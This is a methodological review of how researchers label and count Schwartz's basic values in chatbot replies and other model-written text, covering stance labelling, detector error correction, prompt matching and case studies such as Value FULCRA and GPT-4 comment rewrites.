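A reply can mention obedience in order to recommend it or to argue against it. If researchers record only presence, both replies add equally to the assistant's rate for conformity. Recording stance as well solves this problem, but existing schemes differ in what they keep apart:

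| Scheme | Value absent | Value discussed neutrally | Value opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| *Value FULCRA* | 0 | No separate label | −1 |
| Abbo and Belpaeme | Not present | Not present | Not present |
| Zhang and colleagues, valence | No separate label | 0 | −1 or −2 |
| *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | Low rating | Low rating | Low rating |

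Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that treating neutral and opposed replies alike is a limitation. It matters less for their test of whether a prompt could make a model express a chosen value. In a profile of an assistant's values, it would hide the difference between an assistant that never mentions tradition and one that regularly criticises it.

A single scale from −1 to +1 gives the same tradition score to a reply about bread recipes and a balanced essay on arranged marriage, because neither supports or opposes tradition. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* avoids this by first detecting whether a value is present and then identifying the stance toward it, so an absent value and one discussed neutrally get different labels.

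Zhang and colleagues used two scores. Similarity, from 1 to 6, measures how much the writer resembles someone for whom the value is a guiding principle. Valence, from −2 to +2, measures whether the reply defends or criticises the value. A reply that affirms a value but concedes some risks gets +1, which is useful for advice, where support often comes with reservations. The judge scored only the two values in conflict in each dilemma, so it rarely had to score an absent value.

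To check GPT-4o as the judge, three data science students scored 150 of the replies. The average correlation between two students was 0.76 for both similarity and valence. Between GPT-4o and a student, it was 0.75 for similarity and 0.74 for valence. GPT-4o agreed with the students on how to order the replies about as well as they agreed with each other. A correlation would not reveal a constant difference, though, such as GPT-4o scoring every reply one point higher than the students did.

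As in political texts, a reply can support a value while presenting it as constrained, for instance by warning that the user could lose their home.

Trade-offs are harder to label. A reply that puts safety before adventure may still treat adventure as worth having. Calling adventure "opposed" would confuse a lower rank with rejection, since under Schwartz's definition of values, people rank things they consider desirable. A sensible rule is to use "opposed" only when the reply rejects a value or recommends something that undermines it. By this rule, the phone tracker opposes privacy, but advice to wait a few months before a long trip does not oppose stimulation.

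### How *Value FULCRA* labelled replies

*Value FULCRA* aims to describe unsafe chatbot behaviour in terms of basic values instead of a list of known risks. Its questions come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The account below is based on the 2023 preprint, which pairs 2,500 such questions with two replies each from various open models, giving 5,000 labelled replies. The version published in 2024 has 20,000.

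Each reply receives a label for every value item: −1 if the reply opposes or undermines the item, 0 if it has no obvious connection with it, and +1 if it clearly aligns with it. The preprint describes 58 items, but its prompts use the shortened list of 54. The item labels then determine the labels for the ten values. In the phone tracker example, the three items the reply opposes all belong to self-direction, so self-direction becomes −1. The reply also aligns with family security, so security becomes +1.

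GPT-4 produced the first labels, using five different prompts:

1. Identify all the relevant items from the full list at once.
2. Do the same in two halves, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other.
3. Go through the items one by one and label each.
4. Label the reply in the role of an expert in psychology and sociology.
5. Label the reply with the items in a different order.

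The five prompts differed on purpose, because GPT-4's answers can change with the wording of a prompt or the position of an item in a list. A majority vote then combined the five results. For example, if the prompts gave −1, −1, 0, −1 and +1 for privacy, the label would be −1.

The researchers also calculated how consistent the five results were for each reply. Three people with master's degrees in psychology reviewed the replies with a consistency score below 0.6, and their revised labels became final. But the formula as printed equals 0 when all five results are identical, so the threshold makes sense only if the score is reversed, with higher values meaning more consistency.

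For a quality check, the three psychologists and GPT-4 each labelled 200 replies from scratch. GPT-4 was more than 80% consistent when given the same prompt twice. Across different prompts, its consistency was about 0.65 for the items and 0.72 for the ten values, similar to or higher than the consistency between the humans. The preprint does not explain how these figures were calculated, so they are hard to compare with the kappas and alphas of other studies.

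The psychologists agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labeled from scratch. The researchers took this as support for the labels. The higher agreement may partly reflect the shared starting point, since people who see the same suggested label can agree by leaving it unchanged. A stronger test would compare GPT-4's labels with labels from psychologists who had not seen them.

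The checking can also miss mistakes that GPT-4 makes with all five prompts, because people reviewed only the cases where the prompts disagreed. For instance, if GPT-4 made the common mistake of labelling universalism as benevolence with every prompt, the case would count as highly consistent and no one would review it. Checking a random sample of the consistent cases would reveal such errors.

### The values found in replies to harmful questions

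*Value FULCRA* includes two replies to a question about how much hitmen cost. One warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and suggests help for anyone in danger. Its labels are +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The other gives a price range and explains what affects it. Its labels are −1 for conformity and security, and +1 for achievement.

In the rest of the dataset, too, safe replies mostly support security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, while unsafe replies usually oppose them. Among the risks, illegal activity is strongly associated with security, and bias and toxicity with universalism. Hedonism and stimulation are uncommon. These frequencies partly reflect the questions, since a question about hitmen, for example, rarely calls for a reply about pleasure or excitement. Replies about holiday plans would probably show far more hedonism and less conformity.

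Replies supported achievement more than any other value. The researchers connect this to the chatbots' tendency to complete tasks successfully. But Schwartz defines achievement as personal success by the standards of one's society, and a reply that lists prices for contract killings does not promote anyone's success. The label seems to describe the chatbot's competence at the task. If so, nearly every helpful reply would support achievement, and the label would be of little use for studying what an assistant recommends. Annotators should give the label only when the reply presents success or ability as desirable.

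The researchers also trained detectors on the labels. The best, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, got 83% of the labels for the ten values right. Accuracy was only 63% for benevolence. It was 94% for stimulation, but high accuracy means little for a value that is so rare in these replies.

The detector then scored new replies from five chatbots to 500 questions of the same kind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than Vicuna and the larger Llama 2 model on the four values typical of safe replies. Two separate safety measures also ranked the GPT models first and Vicuna last. This is good evidence that the detector distinguishes safe from unsafe replies, but weaker evidence that it can tell apart two safe assistants that give different advice about careers or families.

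### Refusals and warnings

The refusal in the hitman example includes reasons, so an annotator can label them like any other argument. A reply that says only "I can't help with that" is harder to label, and impossible without the user's question. Even with the question, one annotator may infer respect for the law, another concern for the victim, and a third may decide that the reply expresses no value because it gives no reason. Under the ValuesML guidelines, annotators should prefer the value a text expresses most directly, which would favour the third reading. Recording unexplained refusals as a separate type of reply would preserve the fact that the chatbot refused without requiring annotators to guess why.

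A refusal can also oppose a value. If a chatbot declined to help the parent track the daughter's phone, it would protect her privacy but withhold something the parent wanted for the family's security. Someone who labels only privacy would miss half of this trade-off, which is the same one that arises when the chatbot complies.

It is unclear how much a standard warning should count as evidence of a value. An assistant that ends every answer about exercise with advice to consult a doctor expresses concern for health each time, but if the sentence is always the same, 1,000 replies provide little more evidence than one. Researchers could calculate the rate of each value with and without such sentences. If the rate for security falls sharply when they are removed, most of it came from the warnings and not from the rest of the replies.

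### Detectors and unfamiliar text

Most existing detectors were trained on short arguments or on political texts, where security often means borders and public order. Chatbot replies address one person, give instructions, and more often concern that person's health or savings. The 2023 contest winner did poorly on the 2024 sentences, which is a reason to expect existing detectors to do poorly on chatbot replies too.

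Abbo and Belpaeme used a detector trained on the situations collected by Qiu and colleagues. It reached an average F1 of 0.66 on test sentences from the same dataset. With three possible answers for each value, its accuracy was 0.82 for conformity but 0.51 for security and 0.52 for self-direction. Security and self-direction often conflict when people ask for advice, so the detector would be a poor choice for studying advice. The reported scores also cover only single sentences from that dataset, while the study applied the detector to pairs of dialogue turns.

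*Value FULCRA* gives this mismatch as a reason for building a new dataset, since the earlier ones contained only human writing. Its detector fits replies better, but it was trained on answers to harmful questions and would need to be tested again on ordinary conversations.

### Labelling advice about a bakery

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to open a bakery. The assistant replies: "Save six months of living costs first. Then try a market stall at weekends and see whether people come back. In the end, only you can decide." With the 20 categories of Kiesel and colleagues, an annotator might label the reply as follows:

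| Part of the reply | Label without the question | Label with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Save first | Security: personal, supported | Security: personal, supported |
| Try a market stall | Unclear; perhaps Power: resources, supported | Security: personal, supported |
| Only you can decide | Self-direction: action, supported | Self-direction: action, supported |

Someone who reads only the reply could think the stall is a way to earn extra money. The question makes clear that it is a way to test the business while keeping a salary, so the advice is about limiting risk.

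Labels for the user's question should not count towards the assistant's values. In the question, the steady job suggests personal security, and the plan to start a business suggests self-direction. Someone who labelled the whole exchange as one text would probably mark both values even if the assistant had replied only "Ask your accountant".

Two careful annotators could still disagree about several points:

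- **Stimulation.** One may see support for it, because the stall lets the user try something new. Another may see opposition, because the reply holds the user back from a bold move.
- **Universalism: objectivity.** Seeing whether customers return means collecting evidence before deciding, which fits the category's definition. It could also be just a practical detail of the plan.
- **Self-direction: action.** The last sentence closely matches the questionnaire item that Yun and colleagues used for this value, "It is important to her to make her own decisions about her life." But it could also be a polite formula that an assistant adds to any advice.

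Suppose the first annotator marks personal security, self-direction and stimulation as supported. The second marks personal security and objectivity as supported and stimulation as opposed. They agree on whether the value is present in 18 of the 20 categories, which gives a kappa of 0.61. If they also have to agree on stance, they match in 17 categories and kappa falls to 0.43, because they disagree on whether stimulation is supported or opposed.

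Clear rules can settle most of this. If stimulation requires excitement to be a goal in itself, as in the definition from *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, neither annotator should mark it. If annotators have to choose the most directly expressed value, they probably shouldn't mark objectivity either. The last sentence is harder to label. It leaves the choice to the user without naming self-direction, so the rule against counting mere names does not exclude it. Labelling it as support for self-direction is reasonable, provided that annotators treat the same phrase the same way in every assistant's replies.

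The final labels would then be personal security and "Self-direction: action", both supported. If the assistant had instead told the user to resign tomorrow because life is too short for a dull job, the labels would be stimulation (supported) and personal security (opposed).

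## Turning labels into a profile

To build a value profile, researchers give an assistant a set of prompts, label each reply, and calculate how often each value appears. If 60 of 200 replies support personal security, its rate is 30%. Support and opposition need separate rates because they would cancel out if combined.

A value's rate can be the share of replies that contain it or its share of all value mentions, where one value in one reply counts as one mention. *Values in the Wild* reports individual values as shares of conversations and its broadest groups as shares of mentions. A value found in 23.4% of those conversations makes up only about 6% of the mentions, because the average conversation contains four mentions.

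Shares of mentions always add up to 100%, so when one value is mentioned more often, the shares of the others fall. Suppose 100 replies contain 200 mentions, of which 20 are of tradition. If the assistant starts adding a safety warning to 50 replies that had none, tradition falls from 10% of mentions to 8%, although it appears in as many replies as before. The share of replies that mention a value doesn't have this problem and is usually better for comparing assistants.

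### Errors in the count

A detector's correct marks equal its recall times the true number of texts with the value. They also equal its precision times the number of texts it marked. Setting the two equal gives:

marked texts / true number = recall / precision

The BERT classifier that Kiesel and colleagues trained on the 54 values had an average recall of 0.19 and an average precision of 0.40. If a value is present in 100 arguments, a detector with those scores marks about 48 arguments, 19 of them correctly, so its count is less than half the true number. The ratio of the detector's count to the true number differs between values, which also distorts comparisons within a profile. If a detector marks security in 25 replies when the true number is 20, and humility in 2 when the true number is 4, security seems 12.5 times as common as humility instead of five times.

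A correct total doesn't prove that the labels are correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model, Zephyr, that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the others. In 1,000 tweets, that is about 136 errors of each kind, so they cancelled out, but they would not have if the share of hateful tweets had been different.

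The number of values a classifier counts depends strongly on its decision threshold. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted values in 14,569 sentences from news and party manifestos and compared the totals with experts' labels. An ensemble of encoders found 39% too few value mentions at the default threshold of 0.5 and 28% too many at the threshold that gave the best macro-F1. Maximising F1 leads to low thresholds for rare values, which causes overcounting.

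A third option worked better. For each value, Yeste and Rosso set the threshold so that the detector marked the value as often as the annotators had in a separate labelled sample. Missed and false labels then cancelled out, so the total was within 1% of the correct one, and macro-F1 barely changed. With thresholds set on only 50 labelled documents, the total was still typically within 5%.

This worked because the new sentences resembled the labelled sample. The totals for individual languages were off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. A threshold set on one assistant's replies could produce equally large errors on another's.

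Many chatbot studies detect values by prompting a language model, and this method can miscount too. In the same test, Gemma-2-9B overcounted value mentions by 61% to 86% when prompted with examples, and undercounted them by 54% after fine-tuning. One prompted version also found stimulation less often in manifesto sentences than in news sentences (1.7% and 4.9%), whereas the experts found it more often (6.9% and 2.1%). Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024, so stronger models may count better, but their counts need the same check.

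### Correcting a rate

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can estimate the true rate from the observed one. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of replies without the value that the detector marks anyway. If the true rate is t, then:

observed rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t

Solving for t gives the correction:

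t = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here it is for two assistants and a detector with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| After subtracting the FPR | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
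| After dividing by 0.6 | 33% | 23% | 10 points |

Detector errors made the gap between the raw rates smaller than the true gap. The false positive rate (FPR) adds the same amount to both assistants' rates, so that amount cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The observed gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by the true positive rate (TPR) minus the FPR, a difference of 0.6 here.

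A's observed rate was too low and B's was slightly too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The detector overcounts if the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 25% in this example, and undercounts if it is above that. Most values are rare, so overcounting can be severe. A value present in 3% of replies would have an observed rate of 11.8%, nearly four times the true rate.

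The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because researchers estimate the TPR and FPR from hand-labelled replies. Suppose they measured both on 100 replies with the value and 100 without, then ran the detector on 1,000 replies from each assistant. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, A's corrected rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Running the detector on a million more replies would only reduce the margin to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-labelled sample. For a value present in 3% of replies, annotators would have to read over 3,000 random replies to find 100 that contain it.

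### When the correction fails

For a rare value, the observed rate can be lower than the estimated FPR. An observed rate of 8% with an FPR of 10% gives a corrected rate of −3%. If a detector never marks humility, its TPR and FPR are both zero, and the formula becomes 0 / 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents, similarly notes that when a checker reports no failures, its result puts no limit on the true failure rate without human labels. It also notes that the error rates and the observed rate must refer to the same unit. Error rates measured on single sentences can't correct a rate for whole replies.

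The correction also becomes unstable if the detector is barely better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the TPR to exceed the FPR, but a small excess is not enough. With a TPR of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.05, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

The most serious problem for comparisons is that error rates may differ between assistants. Suppose assistants A and B both express concern for security in 20% of their replies, and the detector's TPR is 0.7 for both. B ends many replies with stock phrases that the detector mistakes for security, so the detector's FPR is 0.18 for B and 0.10 for A. The observed rates are 22% for A and 28% for B. If researchers correct both with A's error rates, they get 20% and 31%, which increases the false gap from 6 points to 11.

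Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two language models judged whether biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were right or wrong. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the marks with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. One judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler estimated that judge's error rates separately for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

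Yeste and Rosso found that the correction also fails for value detectors. They compared manifestos with news on each of the 19 values, and the nine original languages with one another. In the table, 1 means differences keep their size on average, and 0.5 means they shrink by half.

| Method | Total mentions | Manifestos and news | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 39% too few | 0.72 | 0.38 |
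| Threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 28% too many | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Thresholds matched to annotators' rates | 1% too many | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | Correct | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Matched thresholds, then corrected for error rates | 4% too many | 2.56 | 1.60 |

Calibrated probabilities are scores adjusted so that, for example, about 30% of the sentences with a score of 0.3 contain the value. Averaging them gave the correct total but shrank the differences. The correction for error rates made the differences much too large. For "Universalism: concern", it turned a true difference of 10.2 points into 30.4.

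This result arose because the detector wrongly assigned "Universalism: concern" to 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without it, but to only 2.8% of the news sentences without it. The extra false labels in manifestos happened to offset the usual shrinkage, so the raw difference was about right until the correction enlarged it. Matched thresholds did well on manifestos and news for the same reason, and might not do well on other texts. The same could happen with chatbots if an assistant that often expresses a value also writes many sentences that only seem to express it.

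The safest solution is to hand-label a random sample of each assistant's replies and correct each assistant's rate separately. A method called prediction-powered inference subtracts the detector's average error on the sample from its overall estimate. Suppose the detector marks 28% of B's replies. In the sample, annotators find the value in 20% of replies and the detector finds it in 27%. The detector is 7 points too high, so the corrected rate is 21%.

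Using this method with calibrated probabilities and about 58 labelled documents per language, Yeste and Rosso detected 86% of the 126 clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for counts from matched thresholds. With about 22 documents per language, the method detected 60%, compared with 51% for the counts, and with about six it did worse than the counts. Part of the gain may come from learning each annotation team's habits, since a different team labelled each language. For chatbots, the same annotators should label every assistant's replies, preferably without knowing which assistant wrote them.

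*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a language model to label research data also means choosing its pattern of errors. The same is true of choosing a value detector, so repeating a comparison with a second detector is a useful check, though two detectors can share a bias.

### Values that stand out in a task

A profile can also show which values are unusually common in a particular task. In this invented example, 1,000 value mentions come from an assistant's replies:

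| | Wedding planning | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Other values | 160 | 740 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Tradition makes up 10% of all mentions, and wedding planning accounts for 20% of them. If the two were unrelated, 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 mentions would fall in the top left cell. The actual number is 40. The adjusted residual, which *Values in the Wild* uses, divides the difference by the amount of variation expected from chance:

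(observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share))

The residual here is 20 / √(20 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 5.3. For a single comparison, a residual above about 2 is statistically significant. *Values in the Wild* uses a threshold of 4.33 because it tests 3,307 values, and some of their residuals would exceed 2 by chance.

The residual measures how strong the evidence for an association is, not how large the association is. With ten times as many mentions in the same proportions, it would rise from 5.3 to 16.7. *Values in the Wild* treats a larger residual as a stronger association, but a common value can have a larger residual than a rare one because there is more data on it. Shares are easier to interpret. Tradition, for example, makes up 20% of mentions in wedding planning and 7.5% elsewhere. The test also treats mentions as independent, although several may come from one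 conversation. A detector that makes more false alarms in one task can also produce a large residual when there is no real association.

### Matching prompts, topics and length

Two profiles are not comparable if the assistants answered different requests, even if every label is correct. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% in the main sample. But people had used Opus for a different mix of tasks, and it resisted less often than the main sample in both tasks the paper compared separately.

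Suppose two assistants both express benevolence in 5% of replies about coding and 45% of replies about relationships. If 80% of A's conversations are about coding and 20% about relationships, its overall rate is 13%. If B's are split evenly, its rate is 25%. Giving the two topics equal weight produces 25% for both. This corrects only for the mix of topics. Users of one assistant may still ask harder or more personal questions about relationships than users of the other.

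Giving every assistant the same prompts solves this problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares models' responses to the same scenarios, each involving a trade-off between values. For some of the 26 value categories, one model expressed the values 4.5 times as often as another. Differences in topic can't explain this gap. But the companies' written guidelines for their models do not clearly settle many of the scenarios, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday conversations.

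The instructions around the prompt, including any assigned role, also have to match, because Zhang and colleagues could raise or lower nearly every value by changing the role. They averaged 30 or 45 replies for each score, which reduces the effect of random variation. They also subtracted each model's mean score, much as survey researchers do with each person's ratings.

Length is harder to match. Longer replies have more room for values, but asking for a shorter reply may also change what the assistant chooses to include. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median medical answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters when the prompt asked for detailed instead of concise answers, and its score rose too. The increase reflects both the length and the new content. The length adjustment applied to ten models' scores was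 estimated from two models, so the adjusted scores serve only as a check on the main results.

Researchers studying values could report rates both for replies of the assistants' usual length and for replies to a prompt that sets a word limit. If a gap between assistants appears only at the usual length, users still experience it, but it may come from one assistant writing more.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) scores values by how early they appear in a reply rather than how often. Models had to present their arguments in order of preference, and GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. A value's score is the position of the first argument that contains it, divided by the number of arguments, so a lower score means a higher priority. For example, a value that first appears in the second of eight arguments scores 0.25. The division makes long and short replies easier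 to compare, but the method works only if the models follow the instruction about order.

### Checking a published profile

- Find out whether the percentages are shares of replies or of value mentions, and whether support and opposition have separate rates.
- Check that every assistant received the same prompts and instructions, and compare the average length of their replies.
- Look for the detector's TPR and FPR for each value, measured on hand-labelled replies from each assistant. A single F1 score is not enough.
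- See how the researchers chose the threshold. If they tuned it for F1, expect rare values to look too common.
- Check what the margins of error cover. They should include the uncertainty from the hand-labelled sample, and should treat several replies to one prompt as related.
- Be sceptical of small gaps and of rare values. If the detector's error rates differ between assistants, even a large gap with a narrow margin of error can point the wrong way.

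## What Schwartz labels show about text written by models

Researchers have applied Schwartz labels to several kinds of model-written text, including answers about values, continued dialogues, rewritten comments and morals drawn from stories. Some compared a model with human writers, and others compared two prompts. A few patterns recur, but others depend on what the researchers asked the model to write.

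### When the prompt names the value

In an early study from 2023, Fischer and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. Each prompt was "Elaborate on:" followed by one of the 57 questionnaire items, a definition of one of the 19 refined values, or just the name of one of those values. They ran every prompt five times and counted the words in the replies that matched a dictionary of 1,068 value words. For instance, "danger" and "caution" count towards security.

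| Prompts | Replies | Most frequent value words | Least frequent value words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire items | 285 | Universalism (1,385), self-direction (1,285) | Tradition (322), hedonism (471) |
| Definitions | 95 | Universalism (906), self-direction (443) | Tradition (131), hedonism (176) |
| Names | 95 | Universalism (639), self-direction (519) | Tradition (125), hedonism (127) |

Universalism and self-direction are associated with liberal political views, so Fischer and colleagues considered whether ChatGPT had a liberal bias. They concluded that it showed little explicit bias, partly because people in general also rate these values highly.

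The design could have produced the same ranking without any bias in the model. Universalism covers three refined values and tradition only one, so three times as many prompts were about universalism as about tradition. The dictionary also assigns "society" and "social" to universalism, so a reply about protecting society from crime would count toward universalism each time it mentioned society.

The study gives better evidence that a value in the prompt reappears in the reply. On average, about 42% of the value words belonged to the value in the prompt, compared with the 10% expected if the words were spread evenly over ten values. But a word count cannot distinguish praise of a value from criticism of it, and the model is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

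Abbo and Belpaeme used their 1,000 dialogues to measure how far a prompt can steer a model towards a chosen value. The baseline prompt asked only for a short response, and the candidate prompt also named a value. They ran the candidate prompt separately for each of Schwartz's ten values and scored each resulting reply only for the value named in its prompt.

The model received the whole dialogue, but the detector received only the last two turns, once without the reply and once with it. In a longer extract, values from earlier turns could have hidden the reply's effect, and the reply alone might have been too short to understand.

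A dialogue earned 1 point if the value was gained or retained, lost 1 point if the value disappeared, and lost half a point if the value was absent throughout. The last penalty is smaller because some values do not fit a short exchange. Here are the results for self-direction:

| Prompt | Gained | Retained | Lost | Absent throughout | Points | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 175 | 192 | 118 | 515 | −8.5 | 0.39 |
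| Candidate | 550 | 292 | 18 | 140 | 754 | 0.85 |

The final score rescales the points so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. The detector found self-direction in 310 of the original dialogues. The worst result would be to lose it in all 310 and gain it in none of the other 690, for −655 points. The best would be 1,000 points. The baseline got −8.5 points, so its score is (−8.5 + 655) / (1,000 + 655) = 0.39.

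The average score over the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction rose the most and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that conformity is too abstract or too dependent on social context to express in a short reply. The detector may also have contributed to the small rise. Its accuracy on conformity was high, but its macro-F1 was only 0.57, which suggests that it relied heavily on the most common answer.

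They also saw a default tendency towards universalism and stimulation because these had the highest baseline scores, but both were already the most common values in the dialogues. After the baseline reply, stimulation rose less (from 53% to 66%) than tradition (from 30% to 51%) or security (from 32% to 53%). All ten values became more common, perhaps because the replies were longer than the turns they replaced.

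The experiment used a single model with 13 billion parameters, trained without the usual safeguards so that they would not interfere with steering. Nobody scored the steered replies for the other nine values, so the experiment did not test whether steering a reply towards self-direction makes it express less conformity, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

### When a model rewrites people's comments

In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) tested what happens to the values in human writing when a model makes it more polite. People in India and the United States read a hostile Reddit thread about either same-sex marriage or Islam and wrote a comment. The researchers asked half of them to write constructively, but the instruction made no measurable difference to the style, so they pooled all 234 comments.

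GPT-4 then rewrote each comment in at most 100 words. The prompt described constructive comments as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful, and gave the writer's nationality and stance. Another 51 people wrote comments on different threads and chose their own rewriting instructions, which brought the total to 336 pairs.

GPT-4 labelled the values in every comment, and two of the researchers reviewed all the labels. They agreed at a kappa of 0.87, but both started from GPT-4's suggestions, which tends to raise agreement. The table shows each value's share of all value mentions. The last two columns cover only comments by people who opposed same-sex marriage.

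| Value | All writers | GPT-4 rewrites | Opponents | GPT-4 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 44.5% |

The rewrites cut the share of conservation values by about half overall, and by far more in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage. In comments by people with negative views of Islam, security fell from 38.4% to 17.8%. Supporters' comments changed much less. Among supporters of same-sex marriage, only benevolence rose significantly, and among supporters of Islam, no value changed significantly.

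Added values probably explain little of the drop, although they could have lowered these figures, which are shares of mentions. The first 234 human comments averaged 5.1 value mentions, and all the human and rewritten comments together averaged 5.0, so the rewrites probably did not contain many more values than the originals.

The labels also record only whether a value is relevant to a passage, not whether the passage supports or opposes it. For example, Shahid and colleagues count a passage that shows intolerance as a mention of universalism. Some of the 29.6% in the human comments therefore opposed universalism, so the shift towards supporting it may be larger than the table shows. The judge prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) avoids this problem by using five grades from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns".

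The rewriting prompt probably caused much of the rise in universalism. Schwartz's definition of universalism includes understanding and tolerance, and the prompt described constructive comments as ones that promote understanding. The participants who chose their own instructions were also trying to make their comments constructive, so they are not a neutral comparison. A better test would include rewrites that only corrected grammar, and rewrites by human editors given the same instructions as GPT-4.

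The prompt is a weaker explanation for why the opinions in the comments changed, because a respectful and balanced comment can still oppose same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 had been told what the writer thought. One Indian participant argued against legalising gay marriage because it would affect India's heritage and culture. In GPT-4's version, legalisation would not necessarily affect either. When values changed in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, the stance also became more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases.

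Readers noticed the difference without seeing any labels. Another 180 people compared original and rewritten comments by writers who shared their stance. Without knowing how each comment had been written, they chose the one closer to their own values. They chose the rewrite about 60% of the time overall. American supporters of same-sex marriage chose it 68% of the time, but American opponents chose the original 57% of the time.

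The study covers one model and two topics. On both, people often appeal to tradition or security to argue against a minority, so a model that avoids hostility towards minorities will tend to remove those values. A polite rewrite of an argument about flood defences or a village festival might keep them.

### Morals that fit none of the ten values

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared people and models on a less heated task, stating the moral of a story. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and used software to translate each summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, giving 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote one each, in the role of a native speaker, giving 392 model morals.

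Both models then labelled every moral yes or no for each of the ten values. Wu and Piper name GPT-4o as a labeller in the main text but o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in the appendix. The averages in the last three rows are calculated from the percentages they report for each value.

| | GPT-4o's labels | Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human morals with none of the ten values | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Model morals with none of the ten values | 2.6% | 0.1% |
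| Average number of values, human morals | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Average number of values, GPT-4o's morals | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Average number of values, Gemini's morals | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The 0.1% figure cannot be exact, because even one moral out of 392 is 0.3%, but Gemini clearly found a value in almost every model-written moral.

The difference between 35.9% and 4.8% shows that Gemini assigns values much more readily than GPT-4o. It isn't evidence about the people who wrote the morals, because both figures describe the same 588 texts. The two labellers agreed on 85.3% of the yes/no decisions, and Gemini's rate of yes answers was about 15 percentage points higher, so in nearly all their disagreements Gemini marked a value and GPT-4o did not. For instance, Gemini marked tradition in a moral about how internal conflict can bring down a civilisation, but GPT-4o did not.

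Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of how many human morals fall outside Schwartz's list. Wu and Piper warn against treating the labels as the truth and use them only for comparisons. But both labellers found more values in the models' morals than in people's. They also ranked the values by frequency in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87.

Some of the gap probably comes from how directly the models state a value. The morals people wrote for one Dutch novel included "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy." Neither sentence clearly promotes one of the ten values. The morals GPT-4o wrote for the same novel mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages, and justice is part of the definition of universalism that the labellers received.

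Length may also matter, since a longer moral has more room to mention a value. For that novel, GPT-4o's morals average 16 words in English and the human ones eight. The list of values probably matters too. Several of the human morals are about error and hidden truth, which have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten values but might have counted under "Universalism: objectivity" in the taxonomy of Kiesel and colleagues.

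Wu and Piper may also have widened the gap by discarding and replacing about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled the models' answers and might have come from a chatbot. If people did write some of them, the remaining human morals are less like the models' than they should be. Including the discarded morals did not change the results of an analysis of how similar the morals were in meaning, but that check does not cover the value labels.

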